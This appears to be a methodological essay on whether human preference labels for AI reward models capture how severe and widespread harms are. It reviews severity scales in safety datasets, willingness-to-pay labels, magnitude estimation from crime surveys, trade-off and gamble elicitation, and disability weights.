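People in different countries often disagreed about the ranking. Correlations between countries ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and people agreed more about the most and least severe harms than about those in between. For 18 of the 66 kinds of post, the highest and lowest country rankings were at least 33 places apart. A developer who averages ratings from several countries may therefore get middling grades for harms that raters in some of those countries consider very serious.

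Jiang and colleagues also grouped the harms by topic. Mass-scale harms, such as terrorism and the sale of human organs, had a lower median rank than financial harms such as fraud, but they made up most of the top six in every country. The survey didn't vary the number of victims of any one harm, so it can't show how much that number mattered.

Ratings of AI behaviour also seem to depend heavily on the kind of harm. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that people give more weight to immediate, tangible risks than to abstract, institutional or psychological ones. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how AI models trade safety against practical goals, includes human ratings of how harmful one option is compared with another, on a scale where 1 means much more harmful and 4 means neutral. The averages ranged from 2.12 for small injuries to 3.75 for loneliness or isolation. Among three people who rated the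 same 20 examples, the average standard deviation was 1.12. The paper calls this relatively low, but it is more than two thirds of the 1.63-point difference between the highest and lowest category averages.

### Levels that take reach into account

Some AI safety datasets include the size of the harm in their definitions of severity. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts 265,000 question-and-answer pairs into safe and unsafe, and assigns the unsafe ones one of three levels of harm. Minor harm is slight, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

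Under these definitions, an answer that could kill one person counts as moderate, while one that could cause deaths on a large scale counts as severe. This is better than ignoring size, but the levels are very broad. Serious illness among the residents of one large city and a global pandemic are both severe, so the label doesn't distinguish harm to thousands of people from harm to millions.

The levels can also be hard to apply. The definition of physical harm puts moderate to severe injuries in the moderate level, but a worked example in the guidelines labels advice to beat a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor. Ji and colleagues compared the judgments of GPT-4, annotators, quality checkers and researchers, and found that each pair agreed 82% to 88% of the time. They give no separate figure for severity. The annotators also saw GPT-4's suggested labels before deciding, which probably raised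 agreement.

*BingoGuard* (2025) has four severity levels, and the step from level 3 to level 4 marks a change from individual to collective impact. For answers about invading someone's privacy, the same step also marks a change from detailed to actionable instructions, so a developer can't tell how much a 4 reflects the number of people affected.

Even with good definitions, a higher score is useful only if it reliably indicates greater severity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI-generated images. Members of the public scored each image's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and experts marked it safe or unsafe. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of images experts had marked unsafe. If scores track severity, this share should rise with each point on the scale.

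In some demographic groups, such as East Asian raters, the share did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, although East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Standard measures of rank agreement did not detect this problem. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with other members of the public instead of experts, different groups did worst. A group that appears not to track severity may therefore disagree about what is harmful, and the researchers advise against using their measures to exclude groups of raters.

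### When the number of lives varies

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) analyses a much larger set of choices, about 40 million decisions collected on a website about self-driving cars. Visitors from around the world chose which of two groups a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The groups had up to five members and differed in nine ways, including size, age and whether the members were people or pets.

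Visitors spared the larger group about 75% of the time and the smaller group about 25%, a gap of 51 percentage points. The gap was 58 points for sparing people over pets and 49 points for sparing the young over the old. So people respond to the number of lives when they see both groups together and can count them. These conditions make the numbers very easy to compare, and a choice between groups of one to five shows little about how people would treat a hundred victims or a thousand.

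The average gap also doesn't show how much each additional life matters. It might seem enough to plot how often people spare the larger group against the number of extra lives, but this curve flattens even if people value every life equally. Suppose each extra life adds 0.5 to the Bradley-Terry score gap:

| Extra lives in the larger group | Score gap | Share of choices sparing it |
|---|---|---|
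| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% |

The first extra life adds 12 percentage points to an even split, and the fourth adds only six. A researcher looking only at the percentages could wrongly conclude that people care less about each additional life. Converting the percentages back to score gaps avoids this mistake, as long as choice noise doesn't change as the groups grow.

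No published study appears to have varied the number of people affected while asking raters to compare AI answers. The claim that raters neglect the size of outcomes therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly psychology experiments and surveys about public goods. A developer can still check whether the labels in a particular dataset vary with the stakes.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has 50,000 pairs of answers that raters have graded from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). A random sample would probably contain few pairs in which a bad answer could hurt anyone. The developer should instead draw pairs from topics whose stakes are likely to differ, such as medicine, electrical repairs, cooking and book summaries. Choosing pairs by their grades would distort the comparison between grades and stakes.

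Two subject experts then assess each pair without seeing the grades. If they gave each error a single severity score, their answers could be as compressed as the raters', so it is better to ask them what could happen to someone who follows each answer, and to how many of 10,000 readers it would happen. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) is a useful model for such questions. Its annotators checked whether an AI answer could plausibly affect a particular person or group and whether the stated likelihood of harm was reasonable, and they could say that they were unsure.

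The developer next converts the harms to a common unit. In the earlier example, the dosing error led to three hospital stays per 10,000 readers, and those readers lost 83 minutes in total to the misspelling. If the developer decides that one stay is as bad as 20,000 lost minutes, or about two weeks, the stakes of the dosing error are 60,000 minutes, 720 times those of the misspelling. The value of a hospital stay is a moral judgment, so the developer should repeat the analysis with values ten times higher and ten times lower.

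The last step is to plot each pair's grade against its stakes, using a logarithmic scale for the stakes. A grade should count as negative if the raters preferred the answer that the experts consider worse. Otherwise, a strong preference for the overdose would look like evidence that raters respond to stakes. The results might look like this:

| Stakes (lost minutes per 10,000 readers) | Pairs | Average grade |
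|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 100 | 1.2 |
| About 1,000 | 100 | 1.7 |
| About 10,000 | 100 | 1.9 |
| About 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 |

In these invented results, the average grade rises by half while the stakes rise a thousandfold, an elasticity of 0.06. A three-grade scale can't produce an elasticity above 0.16 over this range, so the low figure is partly due to the scale. The shape of the curve is more informative. Grades rise between the first two rows and then level off, so they distinguish trivial errors from moderate ones but not moderate errors from very serious ones.

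The averages are uncertain. The grades in Nvidia's dataset had a standard deviation of 1.72. If the spread is similar here, each average has a margin of error of about 0.34, and the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.48. In that case, the rise from 1.2 to 1.8 is probably real, but the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance. Individual pairs are much less informative. Lin and colleagues calculate that it can take 97 judgments to estimate the choice probability for a single pair to within ten percentage points.

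If the curve is flat, the developer can look for the cause by asking the experts which errors an ordinary reader could spot and plotting those pairs separately. If grades rise with the stakes only for errors that are easy to spot, raters are probably missing the others, and better-informed raters would help. If grades don't rise with the stakes even for obvious errors, the problem is more likely in the instructions or the scale.

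Separate plots for each topic might show that grades rise with the stakes within both medical questions and book summaries, but that the average grade is the same in both topics. This would suggest that raters compare each error with others of its kind. The grades could then help a developer choose between two medical errors, but not between a medical error and a literary one.

The developer should also list the stakes of every pair graded "much better", the top grade. If the stakes range from 100 to 100,000 lost minutes, giving these pairs more weight in training would increase the influence of the trivial ones as well as the dangerous ones. Rescaling the grades cannot separate them, so the developer would have to collect new labels for those pairs.

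## Asking raters for a number, and calibrating the answers

If a developer finds that the grades in a dataset don't rise with the stakes, they have to collect new labels. The most direct way is to ask raters for a number. The question can take several forms, but in each one the numbers are cardinal only if raters use them in a particular way.

| Format | Question to the rater | What makes the numbers cardinal | Usual failure |
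|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded slider | How serious is this error, from 1 to 100? | Equal steps mean equal differences, for every rater and topic | Serious errors crowd together at the top |
| Open-ended scale | Give each error a number, and double it for an error twice as serious | Ratios between numbers match ratios between stakes | Each rater picks a different unit |
| Open-ended scale with a reference item | If this error is a 10, what is that one? | The same, and raters see the reference item alike | Large ratios shrink |
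| Blank cards | Rank these errors, then put more blank cards where the gap is larger | Every card is worth the same | Nobody places enough cards for a very large gap |
| Expert points | How many points should an answer gain or lose for this? | A point is worth the same on every prompt | Later averaging changes what a point is worth |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay for the better answer? | A dollar is worth the same to every rater | Private units, and a weak response to size |

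### Sliders, cards and points

A slider from 1 to 100 can express a much wider range of magnitudes than three grades can. If the stakes in a dataset vary by a factor of 1,000, the slider allows an elasticity of up to 0.67, compared with 0.16 for three grades. But Whitfill and Slocum object that a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as 5 out of 5, and a finer scale has the same problem.

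The wording of the question also affects the rating. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged companies that had injured customers. Participants found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the harm was severe or mild, but they wanted heavier punishment when it was severe. A rater asked how bad an AI answer is might likewise judge how careless it was. It is safer to ask how much the answer could harm someone who relies on it.

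Blank cards come from decision analysis, where researchers have used them since 1990. Suppose a rater ranks a flawless answer, one with a misspelling and one with a dosing error. The rater puts no cards between the flawless answer and the misspelling, and nine between the misspelling and the dosing error. The older method gives every card the same value and measures each gap as the number of cards plus one, so the dosing error is eleven times as far below the flawless answer as the misspelling is. To put it 500 times as far below, the rater would have to lay out nearly 500 cards.

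Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, drop the assumption that cards have equal value. They cap the number of cards per gap and estimate the thresholds at which a person moves from one number of cards to the next, so a fifth card can count for much more than the first. Their model also gives every possible answer some probability, so one inconsistent answer shifts the estimates only a little. In simulations, the cards improved accuracy over rankings alone, and the new method beat the older ones.

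That is promising, but the simulated people valued options by a formula based on a few measured criteria, and AI answers don't come with such criteria. The highest number of cards also covers every gap above the last threshold, however large. The model assumes equal noise in every judgment, so its strengths are in units of noise, as Bradley-Terry scores are.

Experts can assign points instead. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI models answer health questions. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful behaviour. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the scorer adds up the points an answer earns and divides by the positive points available in that conversation. The overall score is an average that weights every conversation equally, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via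 Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

The division and the averaging remove much of the information the points could give about stakes across prompts. Suppose an answer loses 10 points for a dangerous dosing error in a conversation with 80 positive points available. The error lowers that conversation's score by 0.125. In another conversation, the only criterion gives 5 points for mentioning a clinic's opening hours. Omitting them lowers the score by 1, eight times as much as the dosing error.

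The two papers also treat negative scores differently. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero, so a harmful answer and a lethal one can receive the same score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* lets individual scores go negative and clips only the average. Anyone who reuses the points as training labels should keep them raw, though even then the largest penalty is at most ten times the smallest.

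### Open-ended scales with a reference item

Psychologists have long asked people to rate the loudness of tones or the brightness of lights using numbers with no upper limit. To give everyone the same unit, they assign one item a number, called the *modulus*, and ask people to rate the others in proportion to it.

The same method works for harm. In *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1985), Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues report on interviews with 60,000 Americans. Interviewers said that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and that a crime twice as serious should get 20. Each person rated 25 of 204 crimes. The researchers then expressed the results as multiples of the seriousness of stealing one dollar.

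| Crime | Smaller version | Larger version | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $1 or $10,000 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Bomb that kills 1 or 20 | 43.9 | 72.1 | 0.17 |
| Polluted water that kills 1 or 20 | 19.9 | 39.1 | 0.23 |
| Polluted water that makes 1 or 20 mildly ill | 6.9 | 19.7 | 0.35 |
| Bomb that slightly injures 1 or 20 | 33.0 | 30.5 | −0.03 |

(The elasticities follow from the scores.)

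The scale was open-ended, so people could have given the bombing that killed 20 a score 20 times as high as the one that killed one person, but its score was only 1.6 times as high. The people who rated the smaller bombing had also considered the larger one, because it was a practice item on every questionnaire. A reference item and an open-ended scale evidently don't produce proportional answers by themselves.

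The ratings rise slowly with the number of deaths partly because raters were asked about the crime instead of the harm. A bomb that hurt nobody scored 24.5. If that is the seriousness of planting the bomb, one death adds 19.4 and 20 deaths add 47.6, which gives an elasticity of 0.30. This assumes that raters add the seriousness of the harm to that of the act.

A factory that polluted a city's water scored 13.0 when the description mentioned no victims, and 6.9 when it said that one person had fallen mildly ill. People probably imagined something worse when the description left out the outcome. Raters who see only the text of an answer may likewise imagine its outcome.

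Good instructions help a little. Rated seriousness rose as the dollar value of a theft raised to the power 0.24 in the pilot and 0.27 in the main survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report explains that the main survey had better materials and better-trained interviewers, and that people who don't understand the task give less varied numbers, which shrinks the ratios between their ratings.

### Why dollar answers are noisy

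Kahneman and colleagues argue that a dollar answer is given on an open-ended scale without a modulus. The scale has a meaningful zero and no upper limit, but nobody tells respondents how many dollars correspond to a standard problem, so each person picks their own unit.

They measured the effect in two data sets. In one, 1,441 museum visitors each used one kind of answer to judge some of 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. In the other, 899 people eligible for jury service judged some of 28 injury cases. For each kind of answer, the researchers calculated how much of the variation came from differences between the items rather than from noise or differences between people.

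| Answer | Raw | Logarithm | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of an issue | 16% | – | 28% |
| Payment for an issue | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Punishment rating | 49% | – | 58% |
| Dollar award | 6% | 42% | 51% |

An invented example shows why logarithms help. Carla would pay $1, $4 and $20 to correct three errors, and Dev would pay $10, $40 and $200. They agree on the ratios between the errors, but differences between the errors account for only 43% of the variation in their raw answers, because Dev's numbers are ten times as large and dominate the total. On a logarithmic scale, Dev's answers differ from Carla's by the same amount for each error, and the errors' share of the variation rises to 53%. Dividing each person's answers by that person's own geometric mean raises it to 100%.

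Real answers contain random variation, and the answers of people who give larger amounts vary more. The correlation between a person's average answer and the spread of that person's answers was 0.93 for the payments and 0.90 for the awards. An average of raw dollar amounts therefore depends heavily on a few people whose answers are the largest and least consistent.

These percentages measure how reliably an answer separates the items, not how well it records magnitude. Converting the dollar awards to ranks brings them to 51%, even though ranks keep no magnitudes. A bounded rating scale may do well partly because it prevents huge answers. For preference data, the 42% from taking logarithms is the most encouraging figure in the table, because logarithms keep the ratios and still come close to the 49% for punishment ratings. The improvement for payments was much smaller.

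Dev may also really care ten times as much as Carla, but Kahneman and colleagues find little evidence that such differences are real. If they were, people who pay more should differ in other ways, such as income, but those correlations are usually low or absent. Irrelevant numbers also move people's answers. In one experiment, people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number and said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that. Their own estimates of the number of doctors then rose with the digits. An example price in the instructions, or the starting position of a slider, could easily affect raters in the same way.

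Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. With about 107 people per case, the rankings of the cases by median award and by punishment rating had a correlation of 0.92. For simulated juries of 12, the reliability of the awards was only 0.42. Most preference datasets have far fewer than 12 raters per pair.

### The CardinalPrefs collection

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labeling AI answers, and collected over 25,000 judgments for a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The labelers ranked two answers and then stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. They estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than only ranking the answers. The extra time is worthwhile if the amounts carry information about stakes.

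The amounts are hard to compare because some are in money and others are relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum included both kinds to make the final dataset larger. They divided each labeler's values by the standard deviation of those values, which can put the two kinds on a common scale only if each labeler used just one kind. Each pair in the training data also has only one labeler, so there is no second opinion to check the amount against. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

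The labelers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another. This discourages carelessness, but it gives each labeler a reason to guess what the others would say. A labeler who notices a misplaced decimal point that the others will probably miss could lose a bonus by reporting it.

In one of three checks on the data, Whitfill and Slocum plotted the rescaled amounts and found a single peak with thin tails. They take this as a sign that combining the labelers' answers caused no obvious problems. But labelers who compress large stakes would also produce thin tails.

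They then randomly drew one pair with a high amount and one with a low amount. In the high pair, worth 6.34, the question was about common data structures, and the worse answer was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In the low pair, worth 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately. The labelers clearly distinguished a useless answer from a slightly less informative one, but neither pair involved danger to anyone.

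In the last check, a model trained on the amounts had a squared error 56% lower on held-out pairs than one trained on plain choices with DPO. Whitfill and Slocum reason that the two errors would have been similar if the amounts were only noise, or if plain choices already captured the strength of preferences.

Neither conclusion follows, because only one of the models had learned the units it had to predict in. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 6. A model that predicts gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 has the proportions exactly right, but its mean squared error is 7.7. A model that predicts a gap of 3 for every pair has learned nothing about strength, yet its error is 4.7, which is 39% lower.

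Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to match the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry values, which should reduce the mismatch but doesn't remove the advantage. If the DPO model's gaps had the same average and spread as the amounts but no relation to them, their squared error would be twice the variance of the amounts. Predicting the average amount for every pair would halve that error. Training on amounts could therefore cut the error by 50% just by teaching a model how large a typical amount is. The DPO gaps probably have some relation to the amounts. In that case, this shortcut gains less, and more of the 56% reflects real information, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

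A fairer test would ignore units. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the *Pearson distance correlation*, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps. It doesn't change if a model's gaps are all too small by the same factor, and it is 0 for a model that has learned nothing about distances. Nobody knows the true gaps between real answers, so the test would have to use the held-out amounts instead. Kaufmann and colleagues also retrain their models after shuffling the strength information among the pairs. If a model trained on shuffled amounts reduced the error nearly as much as one trained on the real amounts, most of the improvement would come from the units.

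None of the three checks was a scope test, which is a serious omission because economists first found scope insensitivity in willingness to pay. The question also measures what the better answer is worth to the labeler. Someone without children might honestly pay very little for the right dose of a child's medicine, and someone with children might pay no more for a correct dosing sheet for a whole school than for that single dose.

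A scope test would have needed few answers. Suppose labelers see an error that affects either one person or a thousand, and their rescaled answers to the same version typically vary by a factor of 2.7. About 33 answers to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the amounts they give. But a doubling in response to a thousandfold increase in people affected is an elasticity of only 0.1, so the size of the increase would matter more than its statistical significance.

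### Hypothetical payments

The labelers never had to pay, and people often state higher amounts when the payment is imaginary, which is called *hypothetical bias*. Whitfill and Slocum explain that it is hard to charge people for AI answers, and they cite economic research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. But Kahneman and colleagues report a substantial upward bias in other studies, and in Chung's rainforest experiment the stated donations were about five times the real ones.

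This bias does little harm as long as it is the same for every topic. But if raters overstate what they would pay for safety by a factor of 5 and what they would pay for good spelling by a factor of 1.5, the labels will inflate the importance of safety relative to spelling more than threefold.

One common correction is to ask people how sure they are. Someone who agrees to pay $20 then rates their certainty, for example from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts the "yes" only if the rating reaches a cutoff such as 8. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, combined the results of many such studies. The method worked better than warning people about the bias, and it could remove the bias completely or even overcorrect for it. They call for more studies with real payments.

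A strict cutoff could distort preference data. Raters are probably least sure about technical matters, such as the right dose of a medicine, so the correction would most reduce the amounts for errors about them.

### Calibrating the answers

Calibration needs some errors whose stakes the developer roughly knows. Suppose experts choose 20 such errors and, as in the audit, estimate the harm of each in minutes lost per 10,000 readers. The estimates range from about 100 to 100,000. Every rater judges all 20, mixed in with the other pairs. One of the 20 errors stays on screen as the modulus, with a value of 10. It could be a wrong address that wastes half an hour for one reader in a hundred, or 3,000 minutes per 10,000 readers.

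Even with a modulus, some raters will use larger numbers than others. The developer can correct for this by dividing each rater's answers by the geometric mean of that rater's answers to the 20 reference errors. Whitfill and Slocum instead divide by the standard deviation of all of a labeler's answers, which gives misleading values when raters see different material. Suppose Carla rates medical answers and Dev rates poems. Half of Carla's amounts are $0 and half are $100, while half of Dev's are $0 and half are $1. Their standard deviations are $50 and 50 cents, so after the division the $100 error and the $1 error both have a value of 2. Assigning pairs to raters at random would mostly prevent this, but a developer who sends medical prompts to nurses can't do that.

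Whitfill and Slocum justify their rescaling by the result that multiplying every score by one constant changes nothing. That result does not apply when each labeler has a separate constant. Each pair has only one labeler, so a wrong constant scales the stakes only on that labeler's prompts, and this can change which model comes out best.

Rescaling can also remove real differences in how much people care. For example, of 1,000 people rating the cooking assistant that can warn about peanuts, 25 have an allergy and would pay $100 for the warning and $1 for each of nine other improvements. The other 975 would pay $1 for each of ten improvements, one of which is leaving the warning out. In dollars, the warning is worth $2,500 in total, and leaving it out is worth $975. If we divide each rater's amounts by that rater's average, which is $10.90 for raters with an allergy, the warning counts for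 9.2 for each of them, or 229 in total. Leaving it out still counts for 975, so the labels now favour the answer without the warning.

The developer can avoid this by choosing reference errors that harm everyone about equally, such as the wasted half hour. If raters with and without an allergy give it the same value, the division leaves the $100 intact. But this treats half an hour as equally important to everyone, which is a moral judgment the data can't settle.

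The developer then checks consistency by showing each rater ten of the reference errors again a week later. If the two answers typically differ by a factor of 1.8, a single answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, because both answers contribute to the difference. The developer can also test whether raters are using ratios. A rater who calls error A four times as serious as B, and B five times as serious as C, should call A about 20 times as serious as C. An answer of 10 is within the noise, but an answer of 2 suggests that the rater is using the numbers as grades rather than ratios.

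The answers will probably still be compressed. To correct for this, the developer plots the logarithm of the average answer to each reference error against the logarithm of its stakes, and fits a straight line. If the slope is *k*, answers grow with the stakes to the power *k*, and the inverse power undoes the compression:

estimated stakes = 3,000 × (answer/10)^(1/*k*)

The crime survey's slope of 0.27 gives an exponent of 3.7. An answer of 20, twice the modulus, then corresponds to about 39,000 lost minutes, or 13 times the harm of an answer of 10.

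The same exponent magnifies the noise. An answer that is off by a factor of 1.5 gives an estimate that is off by a factor of 4.5, and it takes about 14 raters per error to reduce this to 1.5. A flatter curve makes the problem worse. With the bird study's elasticity of 0.02, the exponent is 50, so an answer that is 10% too high makes the estimate 117 times too high.

Inversion also can't show how much worse raters consider a larger harm, because the developer has to assume this to fit the curve. If a developer assumes that 20 deaths are 20 times as bad as one, fitting the two bombing scores gives a slope of 0.17, and inverting the scores returns the assumed ratio of 20. Another developer, who assumes that 20 deaths are 11 times as bad, gets a slope of 0.21 from the same scores and a ratio of 11.

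The correction is more useful for estimating the stakes of errors that experts haven't assessed, but only if one curve fits all the errors. In the crime survey, one curve doesn't fit every kind of harm. If the curve for thefts is used to invert the other scores, the same twentyfold increase in victims looks like a 6-fold increase for bombings, 12-fold for fatal pollution and 49-fold for mild illness. A developer should fit the curve on 15 of the reference errors and test it on the other five. If its estimates for those five are far off, each kind of harm needs its own curve.

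When raters' answers barely change with the number of people affected, it is better to leave that number out of the question. Raters can judge how bad an error would be for one person, experts can estimate how many people it would reach, and the developer can multiply the two. This assumes that harm to a thousand people is a thousand times as bad as harm to one, but anyone can see and change that assumption. Multiplying also avoids raising the noise in raters' answers to the power 3.7.

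## Inferring size from trade-offs, gambles and response times

A developer who multiplies the harm to one person by the number of people affected still needs a figure for how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Raters don't have to state that figure. If each option contains a different error, the developer can infer from the raters' choices how many misspellings they treat as equal to one dosing error. In ordinary preference pairs, raters never have to give up a correct dose to get correct spelling.

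### One ratio by three routes

Suppose raters consider a tenfold dosing error 500 times as bad as a misspelled word, and a developer wants to recover that ratio from their choices.

In a *trade-off count*, the raters choose between preventing one dosing error and correcting N misspellings, and the developer varies N. Let D be the harm of the dosing error, s the harm of one misspelling and *q* the choice noise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula:

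P(preventing the dosing error) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D − N × s)/q))

Choices split evenly when N misspellings are as bad as the dosing error (N × s = D), which here happens at N = 500. If s is 1 and the noise q is 200, 88% of choices prevent the dosing error when N is 100, and 12% do when N is 900. If q is 400, the figures are 73% and 27%. Noisier raters switch more gradually, but both groups split evenly at 500, so the noise that distorts reward margins doesn't change the estimated ratio of D to s. The method assumes that 500 misspellings are 500 times as bad as one, and that raters pay attention to N.

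In a *gamble*, the raters choose between an answer that certainly contains a misspelling and one that has a probability *p* of containing the dosing error and is otherwise flawless. If they are indifferent, the two options are equally bad, so s = p × D and the ratio D/s is 1/p. If they are indifferent at *p* = 0.002, for example, the dosing error is 500 times as bad as the misspelling.

This calculation relies on expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory follows from the same four axioms that Whitfill and Slocum apply to a developer's preferences among models:

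- **Completeness:** raters can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** some probability makes the gamble exactly as bad as the certain misspelling, so no error is infinitely worse than another.
- **Independence:** a preference between two gambles doesn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome.

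Raters also have to believe the stated probability. If these conditions hold, gambles measure what a developer needs to know, because choosing between two models also means choosing between different chances of different errors.

In a *choice experiment*, each option has several features, including a common measure such as cost. Suppose some raters choose between medical answers with and without the dosing error, priced from $100 to $1,000. Others choose between summaries with and without the misspelling, priced from 25 cents to $4. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an option's score.

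| Experiment | Effect of the error on the score | Effect of one dollar | Error in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing error | 4 | 0.008 | $500 |
| Misspelling | 2 | 2 | $1 |

The dosing error seems only twice as bad as the misspelling when judged by its effect on the score. Dividing each error's effect by the effect of a dollar in the same experiment cancels the noise and recovers the ratio of 500. Nurses and editors could do the two experiments separately, as long as a dollar is worth about the same to both groups.

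### Where the ratios go wrong

The drinking-water survey suggests that people handle small probabilities poorly, but gambles about rare, serious errors require people to judge those probabilities well. Visual aids like those Corso and colleagues tested might help.

Suppose two raters both consider one error 500 times as bad as another, and each must choose between the lesser error for certain and a probability *p* of the worse one. The first rater treats every small probability as five times as large as it is, so they are indifferent at *p* = 0.0004, which implies a ratio of 2,500. The second ignores any probability below 1% and accepts the gamble until *p* reaches 0.01, which implies a ratio of at most 100. The implied ratios differ by at least a factor of 25.

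Some raters will refuse the trade-off. They may choose to prevent the dosing error however many misspellings they could correct instead, which violates continuity. This could be a considered moral view, since many people doubt that any number of trivial irritations is as bad as a poisoned child. But the developer still has to decide how much effort to spend on each kind of error. Dropping these raters would bias the ratio downwards. If 30 out of 100 refuse, the developer can instead record their ratios as higher than the largest N on offer and report the median, which doesn't depend on how much higher they are.

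Different methods can also give different ratios for the same errors. Gambles reflect raters' feelings about risk, trade-off counts reflect their feelings about concentrating harm on one person, and prices reflect how much money they have. Kahneman and Ritov's respondents even ranked problems differently when stating payments than when making choices.

A developer can check for such inconsistencies by adding an intermediate error, such as a wrong clinic address. If raters consider a 5% chance of the dosing error as bad as a guaranteed wrong address, and a 4% chance of the wrong address as bad as a guaranteed misspelling, the ratios are 20 and 25, which multiply to 500. Neither gamble involves a tiny probability. If a direct gamble between the dosing error and the misspelling gives 2,500, the raters are probably misjudging the small probability. However, mistakes in the two steps multiply,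 so a long chain of intermediate errors would be unreliable.

### Disability weights

Public health researchers have tried to combine paired comparisons with trade-off counts on a large scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, so it has to add the losses from deaths to the losses from illnesses that don't kill. It does this with *disability weights*, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 loses the equivalent of two years of life.

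An earlier set of weights, published in 1996, came from a small group of health professionals, partly through a trade-off method that drew technical and ethical objections. For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues instead surveyed the public, with 13,902 respondents in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier, producing 379,492 comparisons covering 220 health states.

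The comparisons gave each state a score, but only in units of choice noise and without a fixed point for death. To anchor the scores, some online respondents also answered trade-off questions about 30 of the states. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which later repeated the survey in Europe, gives the wording. Respondents compared two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a nonfatal illness that causes lifelong problems. Respondents chose the programme with the greater benefit for the population's health. Someone who considers 1,000 deaths equal to 5,000 cases of the lifelong illness gives that illness a weight of about 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

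Salomon and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating the comparison scores to ln(w/(1 − w)), where *w* is the weight from the trade-off questions. They used the line to convert the scores of all 220 states into weights. They therefore needed the trade-off answers only to set the line's slope and intercept.

Under this conversion, equal steps in the comparison score can represent very different losses of health. A step that raises the disability weight from 0.005 to 0.05 would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.36 if repeated, so the second loss is roughly seven times as large as the first. If raters judge AI errors in the same way, reward margins will understate the difference between serious errors even when noise is constant. The researchers chose this curve because of earlier evidence about how disability weights are distributed, so the comparisons alone don't prove that it is right.

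The final weights ranged from 0.003 for the long-term effects of a treated fracture to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia, a ratio of about 250. Results from each survey correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This is good evidence that people in very different places order health problems similarly. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the differences, because only online respondents, 93% of whom had higher education, answered the trade-off questions.

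Haagsma and colleagues showed that the anchor was unreliable. They surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, of whom only a quarter had a high level of education. When the number of people spared a lifelong illness rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share choosing that programme should have risen steeply, but it rose by 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made little difference.

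Haagsma and colleagues think many people may have answered at random. The same panel did better on paired comparisons, where people who saw a pair twice chose the same person about three quarters of the time. The trade-off question itself was therefore probably too hard. Because choices responded so weakly to the numbers, a small bias has a large effect. If the share rises by 16 points over this range, a five-point bias towards one programme shifts the number at which choices split evenly by a factor of about 1.8.

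They discarded these answers and used the 2010 weights as their anchor, so their results contain no new information about how Europeans trade illness against death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* describes a survey that also took its anchor from existing weights, because the general public's online answers to trade-off questions had been poor. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* revised the weights by pooling the new European comparisons with the 2010 data.

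Other researchers have kept the trade-off questions or tried to avoid them. *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* reports a survey that used them again. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) added "full health" and "being dead" to the paired comparisons as anchor points, and also tried gambles, a rating scale and trade-off questions. These anchors fix the ends of the scale, but the spacing of conditions between them still depends on choice noise. People are also likely to be nearly unanimous when comparing death with a mild illness, which makes the distance between the two hard to measure.

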